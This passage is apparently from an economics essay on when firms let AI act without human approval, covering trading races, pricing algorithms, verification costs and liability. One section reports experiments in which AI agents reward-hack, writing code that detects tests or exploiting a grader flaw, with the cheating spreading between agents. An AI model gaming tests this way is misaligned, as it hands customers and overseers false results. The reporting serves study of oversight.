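Accuracy fell because the model usually has to write out its working to get such problems right. Across all the agents, the correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens was 0.82. The instructions that survived in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The two markets produced opposite results because one charged agents for errors and the other charged them for tokens. Both were about equally harsh at the start, when an average agent lost 215 units per round in the first and 209 in the second.

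Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without payments, in which they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this change was not statistically significant, but it may mean that rewriting the instructions tends to make them more careful even without selection. That could also explain part of the rise to 94%, although accuracy in that market ended significantly higher than in the neutral one. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection, because any such tendency would have raised accuracy.

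The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and its agents could not trade or communicate. It included no human-directed firms and no market that penalised both errors and token use. Real customers would abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the result applies best to work that buyers cannot or do not bother to check.

Customers sometimes do not pay for fair claims handling, because few can tell whether an insurer refused a complicated claim fairly. If fair decisions take longer, fairness will decline without any insurer choosing to be unfair. Traits that customers do not pay for can also improve. For example, clear records would spread if quick payment depended on them. Most customers do not pay for human control as such, and it takes time, so under this kind of selection it will last only where it brings something they do pay for, such as fewer expensive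 mistakes.

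## Markets where waiting for approval loses the sale

Waiting for a person's approval loses a firm the sale when the value of an action falls faster than a person can respond and the first firm to act takes most of that value. An insurer loses little by having a person review a claim, because the customer can usually wait a day for a decision.

Suppose an opportunity loses half its value every *H* seconds. A firm that waits *t* seconds for approval keeps a share (1/2)^(*t*/*H*) of the original value. If a reviewer takes 30 seconds to approve, the firm loses about 0.02% of the value of an opportunity that halves every day, and 87.5% if it halves every ten seconds. If the value halves every ten microseconds (millionths of a second), virtually none of it is left by the time the reviewer sees the request.

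Being first can matter even when the work isn't urgent to the minute. A burst pipe still needs mending an hour later, but if the householder hires the first plumber who answers, a plumber who answers second because he waited for approval loses his whole profit on the job. That may be far more than a reviewer could save him by catching a mistake in his quote. In the earlier comparison of two claims businesses, waiting for approval cost $1 per claim.

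| Market | Time in which firms act | What a slower firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Share trading | millionths of a second | the whole prize in a race |
| Online advertising auctions | about a tenth of a second | the chance to bid |
| Online retail pricing | minutes to a week | some profit |
| Cyber defence | minutes to days | possibly control of its systems |
| Professional services | hours to weeks | usually little |

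Online advertising auctions close too quickly for a person to approve each bid. When someone opens a web page, an exchange invites advertisers' software to bid for the space and typically closes the auction after about 100 milliseconds. But an advertiser whose software meets that deadline gains nothing by making it faster, because a bid that arrives after 20 milliseconds has no advantage over one that arrives after 90.

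### Races in the share market

In share trading, which has no such deadline, a lead of a few microseconds can decide who profits. Suppose a firm has offered to sell shares at £10.00 when public news raises their value to £10.01. The firm tries to withdraw its offer, while other firms try to buy at the old price first. Everyone has the same news, so the outcome depends on whose message arrives first.

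Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured these races on the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021). Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. The researchers obtained nine weeks of complete message traffic from autumn 2015, including the messages that arrived too late.

The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a light, which is 25,000 times as long as ten microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's and won only because of random variation in the exchange's computers.

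Races to exploit stock price differences between exchanges made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about £2, but NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* reports 71,000 races a day across the 350 largest companies, worth about £140,000 a day in total on one exchange. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

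The data are now eleven years old. Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?* gives the study's range as $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how long a race may last, and $6.5 billion at 2020 trading volumes. The 2020 figure is based on races from 2015, so it accounts for growth in trading but not for any change in how firms compete.

More recent data suggest that trading is at least as fast as it was. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) followed more than a year of trading in a Nasdaq futures contract and found that the exchange often processed consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart. Races are a plausible explanation, but the paper did not test for them or estimate how much money was at stake.

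The winner of a race does almost nothing for investors, because it has no information that the loser lacks and few investors benefit from a price that adjusts five microseconds sooner. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to buy faster equipment because its rivals might, and once they all have it, none has an advantage. Investors pay for this because firms that post offers charge more to cover what they lose when others trade against their outdated prices. The earlier move from trading floors to electronic markets did help investors by making trading cheaper, but the useful part of that gain did not depend on the last few microseconds.

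Slower firms can still survive in this market. Firms outside the top six posted about 58% of the offers that racers took. In a model that Aquilina and colleagues describe, such firms lose every race but break even because the price of trading is high enough to cover their losses. But these firms also use software, and a firm whose staff approved each price change would be thousands of times slower. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a study of dark pools, which are private venues that hide orders before they trade. In that study, fast traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of trades at outdated prices.

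### Shops that change prices at different speeds

Online shops change prices far more slowly than share traders, but speed still helps them. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) tracked allergy medicine prices at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two could change prices within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so only early each Sunday. The two fastest reacted quickly when a slower retailer changed a price. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly ones charged about 30% more.

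The fast retailers charged less than the slow ones, but Brown and MacKay argue that the difference in speed raises prices at all of them. Suppose a shop that can reprice only on Sundays sells 100 packets a week at $12, making $4 on each. If it cut the price to $10 and its rival did nothing, it would sell 250 packets, making $2 on each, and its weekly profit would rise from $400 to $500. But if the rival matches the cut within an hour, the slow shop goes back to selling 100 packets and makes only about $200. So it keeps its price at $12, and the rival has no need to lower its own.

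Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the five retailers' average prices and market shares. Average prices were 5% higher and profits 10% higher than in a market where all five set prices at the same time. The fast retailers gained most, but the slow ones could also benefit because everyone's prices rose. In the model, each firm has a reason to choose a different repricing speed from its rivals, so competition does not push every firm towards the fastest software.

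In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), Brown and MacKay show that, in a model, one fast firm can push prices up by itself, even when its rival cares only about current profit and cannot collude. The fast firm chooses a high price that it wants the rival to charge, and programs its software to undercut the rival if the rival charges less. The rival then earns the most by charging that price. The fast firm must commit to this rule for several periods, because otherwise it would be tempted to undercut a compliant rival for a quick profit.

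The strategy can work even on a rival that doesn't know about the algorithm. The rival tries a lower price, sees few extra sales because the fast firm has already responded, and wrongly concludes that customers care little about price. In some versions of the model, customers are worse off than if the two firms had colluded. These results are theoretical, but Brown and MacKay cite evidence that German petrol stations changed prices more often, and charged more, after they adopted pricing algorithms.

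The fast firm earns this extra profit without a better product, lower costs or quicker delivery. If an autonomous shop overtakes a human-directed one this way, its success doesn't show that it serves customers better. The human-directed shop could also copy the method without giving up much control. Brown and MacKay observe that firms rarely change their pricing rules even when their software changes prices constantly, so a manager could approve the rule on Monday and let the software apply it all week.

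### Buyers that take the first offer

Speed can also win sales from buyers who have no reason to hurry. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents ordered food or hired contractors for customers, and other AI agents represented the businesses. The buying agents were supposed to find the business that met every requirement at the lowest price, but they tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good offers. A restaurant whose owner took twenty minutes to approve each quote would have lost most of these customers to restaurants with worse offers.

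More capable models may be less likely to take the first offer. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 AI models to choose between hotel rooms. Five of the weaker models picked whichever hotel was listed first in 88% to 100% of cases, almost regardless of price or quality. More capable models responded much more consistently to price and quality. The study varied the order of the list, not how quickly sellers replied, so a capable agent might still accept an early offer instead of waiting for a better one.

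In any case, the restaurant owner can easily fix this by approving a menu and a range of discounts once and letting software reply to every request that falls within them.

### Limits in place of approvals

The same approach works in much faster markets. In Drexler's terms, people keep the strategic decisions and leave the tactical ones to software. A trading firm's managers can cap order size and the total amount at risk, have the software stop when losses reach a set level, and review a sample of trades in the evening. Nobody needs to think about a single £2 race, so if the limits work, the firm loses little control by not approving each one.

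Simple limits can prevent absurd results. Brown and MacKay describe two booksellers on Amazon whose software set each seller's price as a multiple of the other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised prices by about 27%, until a book cost nearly $24 million. From a starting price of $50, that takes about 55 rounds, and a maximum price of $500 would have stopped the increases after ten.

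The US broker Knight Capital had a limit in 2012, but its software did not enforce it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, explained the failure in a 2013 order. A technician had installed new order-routing software on only seven of Knight's eight servers, leaving old code on the eighth. When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server did not detect that customers' orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more orders. It made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

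Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a quick human response would have been expensive. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

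The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders. The firm ended up with positions totalling about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic block at that point could have prevented almost all of the loss, but a person monitoring the trades with an off-switch could not have reacted in time.

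Liability alone did not make Knight careful. The firm bore the trading loss itself, needed emergency funding within days and merged with a competitor the next year. It therefore paid for close to 100% of the harm, yet it had not built a control that would have cost far less than the accident.

US law already required better controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. A broker's chief executive must also certify the controls every year. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

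The European Union's rules, which have applied since 2018, are more detailed. Trading firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders, be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and have monitoring that alerts them within five seconds of a problem. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Someone chosen by senior management must also authorise each new trading system and each substantial change to one.

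Neither the US nor the EU rules require a person to approve individual orders. They call for human decisions when there is time to make them, before a system starts and after it stops. Because the same rules apply to competing firms, a firm doesn't fall behind by following them.

Limits on each firm cannot prevent all the harm that firms cause together. During the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered within minutes. Aldridge notes that high-frequency traders made the crash worse as offers to trade disappeared, though they did not trigger it. US exchanges now halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day before late afternoon, which gives people time to find out what is happening. Because the halt applies to every firm, none loses trades to its rivals by pausing, as it would if it paused alone.

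### Removing the reward for speed

Exchanges could go further and make small differences in speed worthless. In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, then matches them all at one price. A firm whose order arrives a microsecond before its rival's has no advantage, so firms have to compete on price.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that ended the races would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately (the cost of liquidity) by 17%. Race profits are about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races, and investors' cost of liquidity is just over 3 basis points. On a £10,000 trade, an investor would save about 50 pence out of a little more than £3. The estimate covers only the cost of the races and assumes that the new design would not raise trading costs in other ways.

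Batching delays the effect of news on prices, because no new price can form between auctions. Aldridge describes evidence from Taiwan, where the exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but faster traders took more of the gains and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Taiwan had been holding auctions about every five seconds. Supporters of batch auctions usually propose intervals of a fraction of a second, which might do less harm.

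*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that batch auctions operate alongside continuous markets in Europe and have been growing. But a 2019 review by the EU's markets regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their prices from elsewhere. Auctions that work this way depend on a continuous market, so they could not replace it.

A deliberate delay, or *speed bump*, is a smaller change. The US exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds so that it can update prices that follow other markets before a fast trader exploits the old ones. An exchange could instead delay only orders that accept an existing offer, giving the firm that made the offer time to withdraw it.

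*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, by Budish, Lee and Shim, offers an explanation. Competition keeps trading fees low, and exchanges earn much of their profit by selling faster connections and data. An exchange that ended the race for speed by adopting batch auctions would destroy demand for one of its most profitable products.

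None of these designs would bring back human approval in share trading. Even with five seconds instead of five microseconds, a reviewer could not judge each order, at least when thousands arrive together. Slower markets allow more time for approval. A website on which AI agents hire roofers could collect quotes for a day and show them all at once. A contractor who checked his quote over lunch would then compete equally with software that replied in a second, and the customer would probably get a better roof.

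### When attackers set the pace

Cyber defence has no exchange that could slow everyone down. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more attacks by people using AI agents since September. The agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. Within minutes, they can find a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

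Attackers can let their software act without approval because a failed attack does them little harm and the software can easily tell whether an attack has succeeded. Defenders work on systems that a business is using, and a bad security update can shut down a company just as an attack can. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin describes the view of David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that a person must weigh each defensive action and answer for it because these systems are in use.

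Chismon does not think autonomous defence is ready to be relied on, but some actions are safer to automate than others. The NCSC suggests judging them by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these standards, a hospital could let software disconnect a receptionist's laptop when it behaves strangely, because someone can reconnect it ten minutes later. Shutting down the system that holds patients' prescriptions would need a person's approval, even at night.

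Defenders can also do much of the work before an attack, when there is time to think. For example, a company can delete its unused keys in advance instead of rushing to find them during an attack. The agency says that the recent attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

But the time available for approval is shrinking. On December 1, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the NCSC urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That leaves enough time for an engineer to approve an update, but not for a committee that meets every two weeks.

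An oversight rule would also work differently here than in share trading, where requiring every broker to check its orders gives no broker an advantage over the others. Requiring every defender to wait for approval would slow the defenders but not the criminals.

### How much of the economy is this fast

Few markets require decisions in less than a minute. The $5 billion a year at stake in share-trading races is less than a hundredth of one percent of world output. That figure understates the importance of trading and advertising auctions, which help determine the price of capital and which products people see. But software already makes the individual decisions in both without waiting for human approval, and people still choose the strategies and set the limits at most of the firms involved.

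Most other work has slower steps that no software can skip. An online pharmacy may change its prices every hour, but a van still takes a day to deliver the tablets. A client who asks an accountant for a tax return rarely minds whether it arrives on Tuesday or Wednesday. Even where customers want an answer the same day, a firm loses few sales by taking six minutes for a review.

The wait for a reviewer often matters more than the time the review takes. A request that arrives at six on Friday evening waits 63 hours if the reviewer returns at nine on Monday. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40. A large insurer can spread that expense over thousands of claims a day, but a three-person law firm would have to let its software act without approval, within set limits, at weekends or lose some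 clients to a faster rival.

Customers' patience also depends on what they are used to. When every builder takes three days to send a quote, no builder loses work by taking that long. If one competitor starts to answer within a minute, the others may find that customers have signed a contract before they reply. AI makes such fast answers cheap to provide, and buying agents that accept the first reasonable offer would increase the pressure. The most exposed markets are those where a seller can describe the job fully in a message and price it from a list, such as routine repairs, standard insurance and small software projects. In these markets, a firm can usually approve its prices and terms in advance and reply just as fast, so speed alone gives it little reason to let AI run the rest of the business.

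## What it costs to check autonomous work

High verification costs burden firms that check their AI work and make buyers and insurers wary of firms that don't. Which firms they hurt more depends largely on whether buyers can tell if the work was checked.

An insurer might pay a claims contractor $50 per claim for work it knows a person has checked, and $42 for unchecked work. A contractor that checks its work spends $47 per claim, and one that doesn't spends $40. Both can make a profit if the insurer can tell them apart. If it can't, and guesses that half of contractors check their work, it will offer everyone about $46. The contractor that checks loses money at that price and leaves the market, and the insurer then lowers its offer to $42. Catalini and colleagues expect AI labour to become a "lemons market" of this kind, in which unchecked work drives out checked work.

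Large buyers can protect themselves by auditing a sample. In the earlier claims example, about 480 error-free audits were enough to show that software could safely run without a reviewer. At $4 each, those audits cost $1,920. A contractor that updates its software every month and repeats the audits each time would spend about $23,000 a year, or 2.3 cents per claim if it handles a million claims a year. A contractor with 5,000 claims a year could review every claim for less than that, $20,000, and it receives fewer than 480 claims in a month. Proving that unreviewed software works therefore costs a small autonomous firm much more per claim than a large one.

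A human-directed firm can instead try to prove that a person took part. Catalini and colleagues suggest tamper-evident logs and digital signatures, and expect buyers to pay extra for work that carries a credible "human-approved" mark. But a log showing that an adjuster clicked "approve" doesn't prove that she read the file.

### Two costs and four kinds of task

Catalini and colleagues' model compares two costs for every task in the economy. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and firms hand the task to AI once this cost drops below a person's wage. The cost to verify the result is

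*w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time until a mistake shows, and *S* is the expert's experience. A firm checks the work only if this cost is within its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for a check.

The delay *t* can range from milliseconds, when a programmer's code fails to compile, to years, when an investor learns that a start-up was a bad choice. In the model, a long delay makes checking expensive even if the check takes only an hour, because the expert remains answerable until the outcome is clear. Experience reduces the cost by helping the expert foresee the outcome, but experienced people also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience earns three times the wage, each check costs 50% more.

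The two costs divide work into four zones, shown here with examples from insurance.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: paying a small claim for spoiled food | Runaway Risk Zone: setting aside money for injuries that take ten years to settle |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a flooded kitchen | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing the next chief executive |

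The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that AI does more cheaply than people and that people can afford to check. Suppose AI is cheaper for 40 out of 100 kinds of task, and people can afford to check 30 of those. Firms could then automate 10 kinds of task that people can't afford to check. If cheaper computing raises the 40 to 90, but the 30 rises only to 45, that number grows from 10 to 45.

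Firms may still do good business in the Runaway Risk Zone for years. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an AI-run hedge fund that earns steady returns by taking on the risk of a rare collapse. The fund looks excellent by every available measure until the collapse. A human-directed fund that refused to take that risk would earn less in the meantime and might lose its investors.

People don't need to understand how a system works to check what it produces. A mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how the AI found it. The danger comes when people can make something long before they can test it. Catalini and colleagues cite thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could establish its long-term effects.

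### Why human checking might decline

Catalini and colleagues argue that keeping a human in the loop is unstable because automation shrinks the supply of people who can check the work. They call one cause the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, people gain experience through practice and lose a fixed fraction of that experience each year. The practice comes from routine work, which firms automate first.

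In the model, if AI takes over 80% of routine work, nothing replaces the lost practice, and experience fades by 10% a year, the stock of experience falls by about 31% in five years and 69% in twenty. If wages and delays stayed the same, checking would then cost about 1.5 times as much after five years and 3.2 times as much after twenty. This decline is slow compared with recent AI progress, so in the next few years the growing volume of AI work will probably strain human checking more than fading skills will.

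There are some early signs of the mechanism. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. They also cite research showing that robotic surgery left trainee surgeons to learn essential skills through unofficial practice. Insurers could let trainees practise by deciding old claims whose outcomes are known. But this kind of practice is limited, because AI could learn any task that a simulation reproduces perfectly.

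The other cause is the Codifier's Curse, in which experts' corrections help train the software that replaces them. Experts as a group would be better off withholding their knowledge, but each one has a reason to sell it. If one senior adjuster refuses to label difficult claims for an AI developer, another with similar experience will take the fee, and the first will lose her advantage anyway.

The budget for checking also depends on who pays for failures. A firm in the model weighs the cost of checks against the cost of the failures it expects to pay for. Its best checking budget rises with the amount of AI work and the share of harm it pays for, and falls as the AI becomes more trustworthy. If firms pay for none of their failures, they cut checking to the minimum, as the break-even condition implies. Experts then work mainly where failures are expensive for the firm, such as in health care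 and finance.

The model's main assumption, that human time limits verification, is partly a matter of definition. Once a computer can run a check, such as a software test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution, and they reserve "verification" for the checks computers can't run. Human time will always limit verification defined this way. How much that matters to a firm depends on how much of its checking computers can't do, and for some work that share is shrinking fast.

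### What computers can now check

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically, in a form a computer can check, that a program meets a written specification. It used to be extremely labour-intensive. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about two lines of verified code per person per working day.

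Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the length of the proofs at a billion lines. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to finish.

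Nobody has to read a proof written by AI, even if the AI makes things up, because a small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). The same method works in mathematics. Experts needed months to verify the original 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2024, mathematicians began a multi-year effort to write a version that a computer could check. Claude wrote one in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026).

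Cheap proofs help autonomous firms in particular. Customers who receive a program with its proof can run the checker themselves, and the result is just as convincing if the seller employs no engineers. A seller's lack of reviewers is then no longer a reason to distrust it, at least for the property the proof covers.

That property may be narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for the 123 libraries rule out crashes, memory errors and similar failures at particular entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled type of computer. They don't show that the libraries give correct answers. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a proof that covers a complete program on the much more widely used x86 chips, from a project that combines AI models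 with expert human guidance.

The software that runs a verified program can also have bugs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the system that ran it.

A greater difficulty is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs become easier to produce, the main constraint becomes writing the specification and choosing its assumptions. AI can help with this too. ScienceToStartup summarises a test in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of problems, though a stricter scoring method accepted only 81.3%. Those problems had reference answers to compare against, which a business deciding what it wants from its software doesn't have.

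In the claims business, a proof could establish that the software never pays more than the policy limit and never pays the same invoice twice, but not that a photograph shows the customer's own kitchen or that refusing her claim was fair. An insurer could therefore use proofs to guarantee that its software stays within set limits, and have its reviewers check the facts of each claim. That makes supervision by exception safer, but removing the last reviewers becomes safer only if the facts are also easy to check.

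### Where checking needs judgement

Some work has no test that a computer can run, and experts disagree about what counts as good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies one such task, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded choice on these pairs 77% of the time.

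The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so its score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Most other models did no better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

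If a bad choice of project wastes $50,000 of computing, a reviewer who is right 77% of the time saves $8,500 per choice compared with one who is right 60% of the time. That would pay for many hours of an expert's time, so a research firm could profit from keeping people in charge of what it studies.

The advantage is smaller on ordinary cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Sometimes they disagreed about whether a technique would work, and sometimes one of them had misread the proposal. The test also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges in *TASTE* had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

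Telling an AI checker to be stricter may only shift work to whoever reviews its rejections. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models can recognise unsound research proposals. With ordinary instructions, Llama 3.3, an open model that is now about two years old, caught 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. Harsher instructions raised this to 55.6%, but the model also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. If 100 of 1,000 proposals were unsound, the stricter checker would correctly reject about 56 and wrongly reject about 230. Someone would have to review all 286 to find the sound ones.

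### When agents copy one another's cheating

A firm might have AI agents check one another to avoid paying people to do it. The agents may share blind spots, and recent experiments suggest they could also learn bad habits from the work they see.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests for each program expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report tasks they couldn't complete.

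When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Telling agents, in one sentence of the instructions, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led some to cheat before they had seen any example of cheating.

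The AI reviewer in these experiments used the same model as the agents it checked, yet it approved only one of 172 cheats. This suggests that similar systems don't always share blind spots, but code that singles out a particular test is fairly easy to recognise. An AI reviewer might be much worse at spotting a plausible misreading of an insurance policy if it would have misread the policy the same way.

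The rejected cheats still did damage, because 59 of 172 agents also cheated after seeing them in the shared record, where they were almost always labelled as rejected by the reviewer. A firm with this reviewer would probably catch most of those attempts too, so it would mainly suffer delays and wasted computing, but a firm that relied on the automatic tests alone would deliver the cheats to its customers.

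Cheating that spreads also makes occasional audits less reliable. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. They started at 11:18 and had solved 37 problems correctly by 12:15, when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the trick had spread through the group's shared library, and the agents had "solved" the other 34. A manager who audited the work at noon would have found nothing wrong, even though almost half the results were false by 12:45.

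About 24% of the agents in that study objected, according to tbreak. They audited the false proofs, warned others and filed complaints, but they could not stop the spread. Vaid found that the timing of warnings matters. When agents saw one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

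A firm can apply these lessons without hiring more reviewers. It can keep some tests hidden, accept work only after it passes them, let honest agents halt a process, and start a fresh agent for each job. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. Fresh agents working only from the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate among agents that had started with an empty record.

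The choice of model may matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival, so a firm would need to test the version it uses. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them involved programming. Agents that settle claims or negotiate contracts might behave differently.

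### How much human reviewers catch

Human reviewers can be unreliable too. Catalini and colleagues cite field experiments by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which consultants could not reliably tell which tasks AI did well, and so trusted it on tasks it did badly. Wrong answers are harder to spot when they are written as fluently as right ones. Catalini and colleagues also describe employees who secretly use AI to produce more, because managers measure output but rarely measure careful checking. For example, if an insurance adjuster asks a chatbot whether to approve each claim, her employer is paying her for a review that the chatbot does.

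High volume and rare errors add to the problem. An adjuster who spends six minutes on each claim reviews about 400 a week. If 1% contain a harmful error, her weekly caseload includes about four. If better software reduces the rate to 0.1%, it includes one every two and a half weeks on average. She then has no harmful errors to find in two weeks out of three, and in those weeks a colleague who approves everything unread will have the same record.

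Inattention can make review unprofitable. The adjuster in the earlier cost comparison caught 60% of harmful errors and prevented $12 of damage per claim. If she caught only 20%, she would prevent $4 of damage per claim at a cost of $5, and even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would do better without her.

Managers can find out how attentive their reviewers are by planting errors. If they alter ten claims a month, an adjuster needs about an hour to review them, which costs about $40 in wages, and the results show roughly what proportion of the errors she catches. Supervision by exception may also help her stay alert, because more of the claims she reviews contain errors. In the earlier example, the claims that the screening program sent to a person contained preventable errors four times as often as claims in general.

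None of this lets human reviewers keep up if the volume of AI work grows many times over. Anthropic notes that current institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough, and it expects some to become "agent-only" where agents are faster or cheaper. A firm that wants to keep people in charge will have to choose which work those people check, and the best choice depends on the kind of work.

### Which firm each kind of work favours

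The table assumes that AI can already do the work cheaply.

| Kind of work | Cost of checking | Firm it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A computer can check the whole result, as with a mathematical proof | Very low, and buyers can repeat the check | Autonomous |
| Mistakes show within hours and are easy to undo, as with online adverts | Low | Autonomous, within set limits |
| Many similar cases with good records, as with small insurance claims | Low per case for a large firm that audits samples, high for a small one | Large firms that are autonomous or supervise by exception |
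| An expert must study each case, as with a house fire | High | Human-directed if the firm pays for its errors or buyers can see that it checks, otherwise autonomous |
| Experts disagree about quality, as with research plans | High, and even experts are unreliable | Human-directed, by a small margin, where bad choices are expensive |
| Mistakes take years to show, as with money set aside for long-term injuries | Often more than a firm will pay | Autonomous, unless the firm expects to pay for the mistakes later |

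## Liability, insurance and directors' duties as prices on autonomy

A firm that expects to pay for its AI system's mistakes has a reason to keep a reviewer. For liability to have this effect, someone has to notice the harm, make a claim, prove it and win. The firm or its insurer then has to pay, and the expense has to change how the firm works. The priced share of harm (λ) is the fraction that gets through all these steps, plus whatever the firm bears through lost business.

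### How a harm becomes a cost

Suppose a claims business mishandles 1,000 claims, and each mistake costs a customer $2,000. Half of the customers realise that something went wrong, half of those seek compensation, and 60% of those can prove their case and recover 80% of their loss. The business then pays for 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 12%, of the $2 million in harm. Even if everyone who sought compensation could prove their case, the share would rise only to 20%. In the earlier cost comparison, a reviewer was worth keeping only if the business paid for more than 37.5% of the harm.

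| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | The customer never learns that a careful adjuster would have paid |
| Claiming | The loss is too small to be worth a lawyer's time |
| Proof | The firm holds the only records of what its software did |
| Judgment | The law does not cover this type of loss |
| Payment | The firm has too little money |
| Premium | The insurer charges careful and careless clients the same |
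| Changed conduct | The manager who dismissed the reviewer has left before the bill arrives |

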